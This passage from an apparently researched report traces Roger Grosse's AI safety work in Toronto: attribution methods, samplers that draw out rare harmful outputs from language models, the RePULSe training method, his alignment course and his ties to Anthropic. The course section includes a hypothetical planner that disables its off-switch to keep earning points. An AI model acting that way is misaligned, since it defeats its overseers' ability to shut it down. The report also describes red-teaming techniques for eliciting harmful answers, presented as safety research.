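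The largest model tested had 120 million parameters, compared with 52 billion in the 2023 study, and the two-stage tests used only image classifiers. SOURCE's formula is suitable for studying the fine-tuning of language models, which was Grosse's ultimate aim, but these experiments did not test it for that purpose.

### Better inverses and random training runs

SOURCE and the group's earlier influence estimates both depend on EK-FAC, a fast approximation that doesn't get more accurate with more computation. The older iterative method does approach the right answer, but it can take thousands of steps. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues combined the two in a method called ASTRA, described in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025).

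Suppose the task is to divide 1 by a curvature of 0.01, which gives 100. The iterative method starts from zero and repeatedly corrects its guess. A sharply curved direction elsewhere limits the step size, and with a step size of 1, the method takes about 460 steps to reach 99. ASTRA divides each correction by EK-FAC's estimate of the curvature. If that estimate is 0.0125, which is 25% too high, the guesses are 80, 96 and 99.2. EK-FAC alone would give 80, and the later steps reduce the error. On real networks, where the calculation uses random batches of data, ASTRA needed hundreds of steps.

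On the same kind of retraining test, influence functions with ASTRA scored around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when Wang and colleagues averaged over several networks. The largest gain was for a convolutional image network, where the averaged version scored 0.6 and EK-FAC scored 0.25. Wang and colleagues also found that the flat directions, where the iterative method is slowest, were essential for good estimates. This supports Li and colleagues' suggestion that errors in the inverse Hessian were one reason influence functions performed poorly on language models. Still, a correlation of 0.6 leaves much of the outcome unexplained.

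Some of that may be impossible to predict from a single training run. Networks start from random weights and see their data in random order, so two runs on the same dataset produce different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore study how a training example changes the distribution of results across runs. Suppose a model gives some answer with 50% probability in every run. If adding an example changes that to 10% in half the runs and 90% in the other half, the average is still 50%, even though the example had a large effect in every run.

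Mlodozeniec and colleagues also gave influence functions a firmer mathematical basis by showing that they emerge as a limit of unrolling, even when the loss has no single best solution. The two first authors were at Cambridge, and Grosse was one of three joint senior authors, so the work was more a collaboration than a product of the Toronto group.

Other researchers are now trying to replace or test these methods. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues avoid inverting the Hessian by sampling many networks with weights close to the trained ones and using statistics from those samples. They report that the method scales to billions of parameters and gives state-of-the-art predictions of retraining results. If these results hold up, the group's long work on approximating curvature will matter less for attribution.

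*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines where errors arise in methods that, like SOURCE, follow the course of training. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses influence functions to study how language models learn grammar. Checking its attributions by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, which helps explain why few studies of large models include such a check.

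### Steering a model towards rare outputs

Zhao's research draws on a different part of Grosse's earlier work. Before he turned to safety, Grosse published several papers on how to sample from complicated probability distributions and how to judge the quality of the samples. Zhao applied these ideas to language models, where safety testers may want to see harmful answers that a model rarely gives.

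In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) describe a way to find harmful answers that a language model rarely gives. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but a test for harm usually scores the complete answer. If one answer in 100,000 is harmful, generating complete answers and keeping only the harmful ones wastes nearly all of the work. Their method generates many answers in parallel and, at each step, copies the partial answers that look likely to become harmful and drops the others.

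To judge a partial answer, Zhao and colleagues train a "twist function" that estimates the average score the finished answer would get if the model continued from that point. Suppose a model starts with word A 90% of the time and word B 10% of the time, and its answer turns out harmful in 0.1% of cases after A and 50% of cases after B. Then 98% of harmful answers start with B. A correct twist function would make the sampler choose B 98% of the time, before the model has written anything harmful.

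Learned twist functions are never exactly right, so the method also weights each finished answer to correct for how the sampling favoured it. Zhao and colleagues measure how close the samples come to the intended distribution by calculating upper and lower bounds on the total weight of all possible answers. A smaller gap between the bounds indicates better samples. They cite papers that Grosse co-wrote in 2015 and 2016 for this use of two bounds. The upper bound requires at least one sample known to come from the intended distribution, which is not always available.

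Zhao and colleagues found that the method worked well for eliciting undesirable outputs from a model, writing reviews with a chosen sentiment, and filling in missing text. The paper won a Best Paper Award at ICML 2024, one of the main machine learning conferences. Zhao leaves open whether the method will scale to larger models.

### Making bad outputs rarer

Finding bad outputs is useful for training as well as testing. Developers commonly align language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a second network called a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This directly discourages a bad answer only when the model produces it, so as bad answers become rare, training discourages them less. If one answer in a million is bad, a model that answers 20,000 prompts once per pass will produce a bad answer about once every 50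 passes. At the same rate, it would still produce thousands of bad answers across billions of queries.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with a method called RePULSe. They train a second language model to look for the main model's failures. Its target is to produce each answer with a probability proportional to

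(main model's probability of the answer) × e^(−β × reward)

where β sets how strongly to favour low rewards. The first factor keeps the search on answers that the main model might really give, and the second moves it towards bad ones. The main model then trains on two signals. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises its average reward, and an added term lowers the probability of the bad answers that the second model finds. The second model keeps learning throughout, so it can follow the main model's remaining weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues also chose a training objective that pushes it to cover many kinds of bad answer, since finding one kind over and over would leave the others in place.

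They first tried this on a very small language model that completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens. Because the answers were so short, they could calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Standard reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe continued to reduce it, reaching a much lower level with almost the same average reward.

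The more realistic experiments used models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters and a mix of ordinary and adversarial prompts. RePULSe needs two sets of samples per step, so Zhao and colleagues gave it half as many updates to keep the comparison fair. It still achieved a better trade-off between average performance and the frequency of bad answers, particularly where bad answers were already rare. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack, although that test covered only ten prompts.

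Both experiments counted an answer as bad if the reward model scored it very low. The same reward model guided the training, so both the training and the measurement would have missed harmful answers that it scored too highly. Zhao and colleagues set a strict threshold by reading examples, knowing it would miss some bad answers.

RePULSe also lost its advantage when training was far from finished, because the extra updates then helped the standard methods more. A well-trained model might produce too few bad answers at the start for the second model to learn much from, which is a problem for using the method on frontier models. If the method works, it also creates a risk, because the second model is deliberately trained to be harmful. Zhao and colleagues consider this risk minor at the scale of their experiments, but warn that a capable version could do serious damage if someone stole or released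 it.

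## The alignment course, the Schwartz Reisman chair and the tie to Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

Grosse taught a graduate course on AI alignment in Toronto in the winter term of 2024. As far as he knew, it was the fifth time anyone had taught the subject as a regular course at a major university. All but one of the other courses had started within the previous six months.

In *About This Course*, his introduction for students, Grosse explained why the subject needed a course. He argued that most of the harm AI does today follows directly from what people designed it to do. For instance, analysing data about millions of consumers puts their privacy at risk, and a program that makes convincing images can spread misinformation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a single system's ability to act competently across many domains, adds risks that are harder to foresee. Such a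 system may be dangerously capable in areas nobody thought to check, such as biotechnology or cyberwarfare, and it may pursue goals without human oversight. In his view, researchers therefore have to anticipate what the systems of the coming decade will be able to do and what will motivate them.

### Studying systems that nobody has built

Roughly the first half of the course covered idealised models of powerful AI. One was the optimal planner, which always chooses the actions with the best expected result. Another was universal induction, a theoretical prediction method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Grosse acknowledged that real AI systems will differ from these models in crucial ways. But researchers can often work out precisely how an idealised model would behave, then change an assumption and see whether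 the conclusion still holds.

Suppose a planner can earn one point a day for ten days, but its owners intend to switch it off after the fourth day. If it works until then, it earns 4 points. If it spends the first day disabling the switch, it earns 9. An optimal planner therefore disables the switch, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving. A planner that maximizes only the current day's points leaves the switch alone, because disabling it would lose a point and gain nothing. The choice depends on how far ahead the system plans, which researchers can look for in a real system.

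The second half covered how to train language models with human feedback, explain their behaviour through their internal workings, keep them harmless under attack, and oversee them on work that people struggle to check. Students also looked at social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, as a way to reflect the values of a diverse public. Grosse said the field still needed to figure out how well, if at all, the concept of alignment fits language models.

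Grosse had students present papers in seminars on topics with a good published literature, such as robustness. He lectured on topics that nobody had yet organised for AI researchers. Many of the field's founding ideas came from outside universities and were scattered across the internet, in forms that were hard to absorb or evaluate. Organising them into lectures was probably the course's most original contribution. Grosse called the format very experimental and thanked the students for being "the guinea pigs".

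In fall 2026 Yevgeny Liokumovich, a University of Toronto mathematician, taught a graduate course on mathematics for AI safety at the Fields Institute, a mathematical research centre in Toronto. The Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* lists Grosse's notes under similar courses, along with those of Lionel Levine at Cornell and Boaz Barak at Harvard. Liokumovich's and Grosse's courses share several topics, including human feedback, oversight and idealised agents. But none of the suggested readings are by Grosse, and the listing doesn't show that Liokumovich based his course on Grosse's.

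### One chair becomes two

The Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) studies technology and society across disciplines. The University of Toronto created it after a 2019 gift from the business leaders Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, was its first director and held its only chair. When her term as chair ended in June 2024, the institute made David Lie, a computer security expert, its director and added a second chair. Grosse and David Duvenaud began five-year terms as chairs on 1 July 2024, according to the institute's *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* (2024).

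Both men were also working with Anthropic. Grosse had helped develop a safety tool there, while Duvenaud was designing ways to test for and reduce catastrophic misalignment in future models. Hadfield, an earlier holder of the chair, also had a tie to a frontier lab. She was a senior policy adviser to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, according to the University of Toronto's *What Now?*, so she held that role for most of her term.

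Lie wanted to make Toronto the primary place in Canada, and perhaps in the world, for AI safety research and discussion. In the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles*, he said the two chairs had a vital role in driving the institute's research and sharing its findings. Duvenaud hoped to host visitors and bring in lawyers and economists, so that governments would have credible people to consult. Grosse emphasised research and said he was excited to join an interdisciplinary community well placed to work on catastrophic risks.

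These were hopes at the start of a five-year term. The clearest results since then are papers from Grosse's group, including its 2025 work on training data attribution and rare outputs. But the group was already studying both subjects before July 2024, so the chair may have supported this research without changing its direction.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's interests are much wider than alignment, so its growth is not a good measure of Grosse's work as chair. It took on eight faculty affiliates and three postdocs in 2025, according to its *New cohort of SRI faculty affiliates and postdocs announced for 2025*. The institute's *Eight research leads drive SRI’s mission forward with new projects* describes projects planned for 2025–26, including work on trust, creative teaching and democratic fairness.

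### What the AI2050 fellowship funds

Grosse also became an AI2050 Senior Fellow in 2024. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, runs the programme, which funds researchers for two years. The University of Toronto's *Roger Grosse and Florian Shkurti awarded fellowships from Schmidt Sciences* gives no amount for Grosse, but the 28 fellows chosen in 2025 could together receive more than $18 million, according to Hintsa (2025) in *Alán Aspuru-Guzik and Sheila McIlraith awarded AI2050 fellowships*.

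The project concerns safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe to use. According to Schmidt Sciences, Grosse plans to address two problems because developers lack the algorithms to make such a case for very capable AI.

One is to find which of a model's properties changed during a stage of training. A company might fine-tune a model to be a better salesperson and unintentionally make it more willing to deceive people. If the company tests only the model's sales skills, it won't notice the change. Grosse's attribution methods start from a known behaviour and look for the training examples behind it. Here the researcher has to start from the training and find changes that nobody knew to look for, which is harder.

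The other problem is to find rare behaviours, such as carrying out a harmful plan, or at least put a limit on their probability. Ordinary testing is poor at this. If a model fails with probability p on each answer, the chance that n independent tests reveal no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate is one in a million, a million tests have a 37% chance of finding no failures. It would take about 3 million tests without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

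The sampling methods that Stephen Zhao developed with Grosse can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a sampler steers the model so that a one-in-a-million failure occurs once in ten answers. The failure is now 100,000 times more common, so each occurrence counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. A thousand samples would contain about 100 failures, and dividing their weighted total by a thousand would give approximately the true rate of one in a million.

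This works only if the sampler finds every important kind of failure. If it misses one, the estimate will usually be too low, and a safety case based on it would understate the risk. A guaranteed upper limit would be more useful, but Zhao's 2024 method can't always provide one.

### What passes between Toronto and Anthropic

Grosse joined Anthropic during a sabbatical and kept a job there after returning to Toronto. He writes that his work at Anthropic focuses on training data attribution, which is also one of his university group's main subjects. His other stated interests include assuring the safety of systems capable of strategic deception and getting reliable information from models that people don't fully trust. The second interest continues the work in his 2021 paper on checkable answers.

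Anthropic's most obvious contribution is large models. The largest model in the 2023 study of influence functions was more than 400 times the size of the largest in the Toronto group's 2024 paper on SOURCE. Grosse is interested in why frontier models behave as they do, which is hard to study at the smaller scale because influence becomes more abstract as models grow.

People and methods have mostly moved from Grosse's group to Anthropic. Juhan Bae brought his doctoral research on influence functions to the 2023 project, and Cem Anil later took a permanent job at the company. Anil's case is the strongest evidence of such a path, but one confirmed hire doesn't show that Grosse's students regularly move there or that Grosse arranged the job.

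Public sources name CIFAR and Schmidt Sciences as Grosse's funders. Schmidt Sciences lists both the University of Toronto and Anthropic as his institutions, so his tie to the company is public. In announcing the chair and the fellowship, the university did not explain how he divides his time, whether he holds a financial stake in Anthropic, or who owns work that draws on both jobs. These terms matter because he works on the same subject for both employers.

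### Who else built up safety research

Toronto already had a varied group of safety researchers before Grosse became a chair. SRI supported one of them, the doctoral student Michael Zhang, through a graduate fellowship. In an interview for U of T News' *Achieving alignment* (2023), Zhang pointed to Grosse and his students' work on influence functions, but also to several other projects:

- Yangjun Ruan and Honghua Dong had helped test, in simulation, what could go wrong when a language model has access to email and bank accounts.
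- Duvenaud and his student Dami Choi had co-written a method for checking that a developer really trained a model on the data it claims to have used.
- Nicolas Papernot worked on trustworthy machine learning, and Hadfield pushed for policies to limit the dangers of frontier models.

SRI credits Sheila McIlraith, one of its associate directors, with a leading role in its growing focus on safety. She was already shaping the institute's direction when Grosse took the chair, and they supervise Andrew Wang together. Geoffrey Hinton sits on the institute's advisory board and probably did more than anyone in Toronto to bring AI safety to public attention. His November 2023 lecture on whether digital intelligence would replace biological intelligence filled the university's Convocation Hall. In October 2026, he and Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal deep learning pioneer, joined 400 scientists in calling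 for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

Mathematicians also contributed to the growth of AI safety research. Kasra Rafi led the launch of a centre at the Fields Institute that studies, among other things, how mathematics can make AI safer and more transparent, according to the institute's *Introducing the Fields Centre for Mathematical AI*. Its fellows can find mentors among safety researchers at SRI and the Vector Institute. This connects the centre to institutions where Grosse works, though it doesn't establish a link to Grosse himself.

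Jacob Tsimerman, a Toronto professor, won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and then took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In September he became scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which aims to develop precise ways of measuring AI risks. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) does not connect the institute to Grosse. The institute is also a doubtful example of growth in Canadian AI safety research, because it is American, has an initial US$10 million from the US funder Coefficient Giving, and plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the Bay Area for a semester.

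The largest sums have gone elsewhere in Canada. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. It received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). That is roughly 500 times the average funding for a CIFAR chair. The federal government announced its plan to create a national AI safety institute before Grosse's SRI term began, so his appointment can't have prompted it.

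### The argument over working inside a lab

Grosse argues for keeping a university post on the grounds that academics can ask more fundamental questions, including ones that "might not be directly on a company's critical path". He expects the answers to help many organisations. OpenAI later built on the 2021 paper on checkable answers, which supports his argument. His current research on attribution is a less clear example because he also does this work for Anthropic, which might have pursued the same questions without the University of Toronto.

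Hadfield raised a different problem when she and Grosse appeared on the university's podcast *What Now? AI*. She said private companies develop almost all of the most powerful AI, so the public and universities can't fully see how it works. A professor who also works at a lab sees more, but may not be free to share it. Hadfield proposed a national registry through which companies would tell governments what they were building, what data they used and what their models could do. Grosse called doing AI research while investigating its safety a "difficult needle to thread".

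The case against joining a lab became more forceful in 2026. In *Bengio: If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) accepted that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he argued that their safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicted with slowing it because a company's main goal was to make the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the claim that each company must reach advanced AI first because only it would use the technology morally. Drawing on his own career, he warned that researchers easily believe whatever lets them continue the work they love. He was recruiting too, and told readers that LawZero and similar groups needed people like them.

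Joe Benton, who had worked on the same Anthropic team as Grosse, made a similar choice that August. He left to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe companies' systems are. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety.

Joe Carlsmith had defended the opposite move a year earlier in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), after he left the funder Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He took the job even though he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more and believed that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, but his decision did not depend on that, because he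 thought a person could do useful safety work even inside a company that does more harm than good.

Carlsmith also disagreed that people worried about AI should devote themselves entirely to slowing it down, because somebody has to use the time gained by a pause to learn how to make AI safe. Staff can also help with restraint from inside, for instance by sharing credible evidence of danger or supporting regulation.

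Grosse conceded much of the case against him, acknowledging that working at a company could change his views, discourage him from speaking and lead outsiders to trust the company too much. He agreed to seek Anthropic's approval only for writing about his work there, and planned to accept its shares for the time being, despite the conflict of interest.

These are general arguments about company staff, not judgements of Grosse, and a professor's position is different. Grosse could leave Anthropic and still have a post, students and a public platform, so he has less to lose by disagreeing with the company. But a university chair also makes him look more independent than an ordinary employee. If he advises a government about frontier AI, officials need to know about both jobs.

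Carlsmith's worry about talent applies more directly to Toronto. He thought Anthropic was already hiring too many of the people who work on AI safety, which could narrow the field's thinking and make researchers reluctant to criticise the company. A professor who works at Anthropic can give students access to research they could not do at a university, but also makes it easier for the company to hire them.
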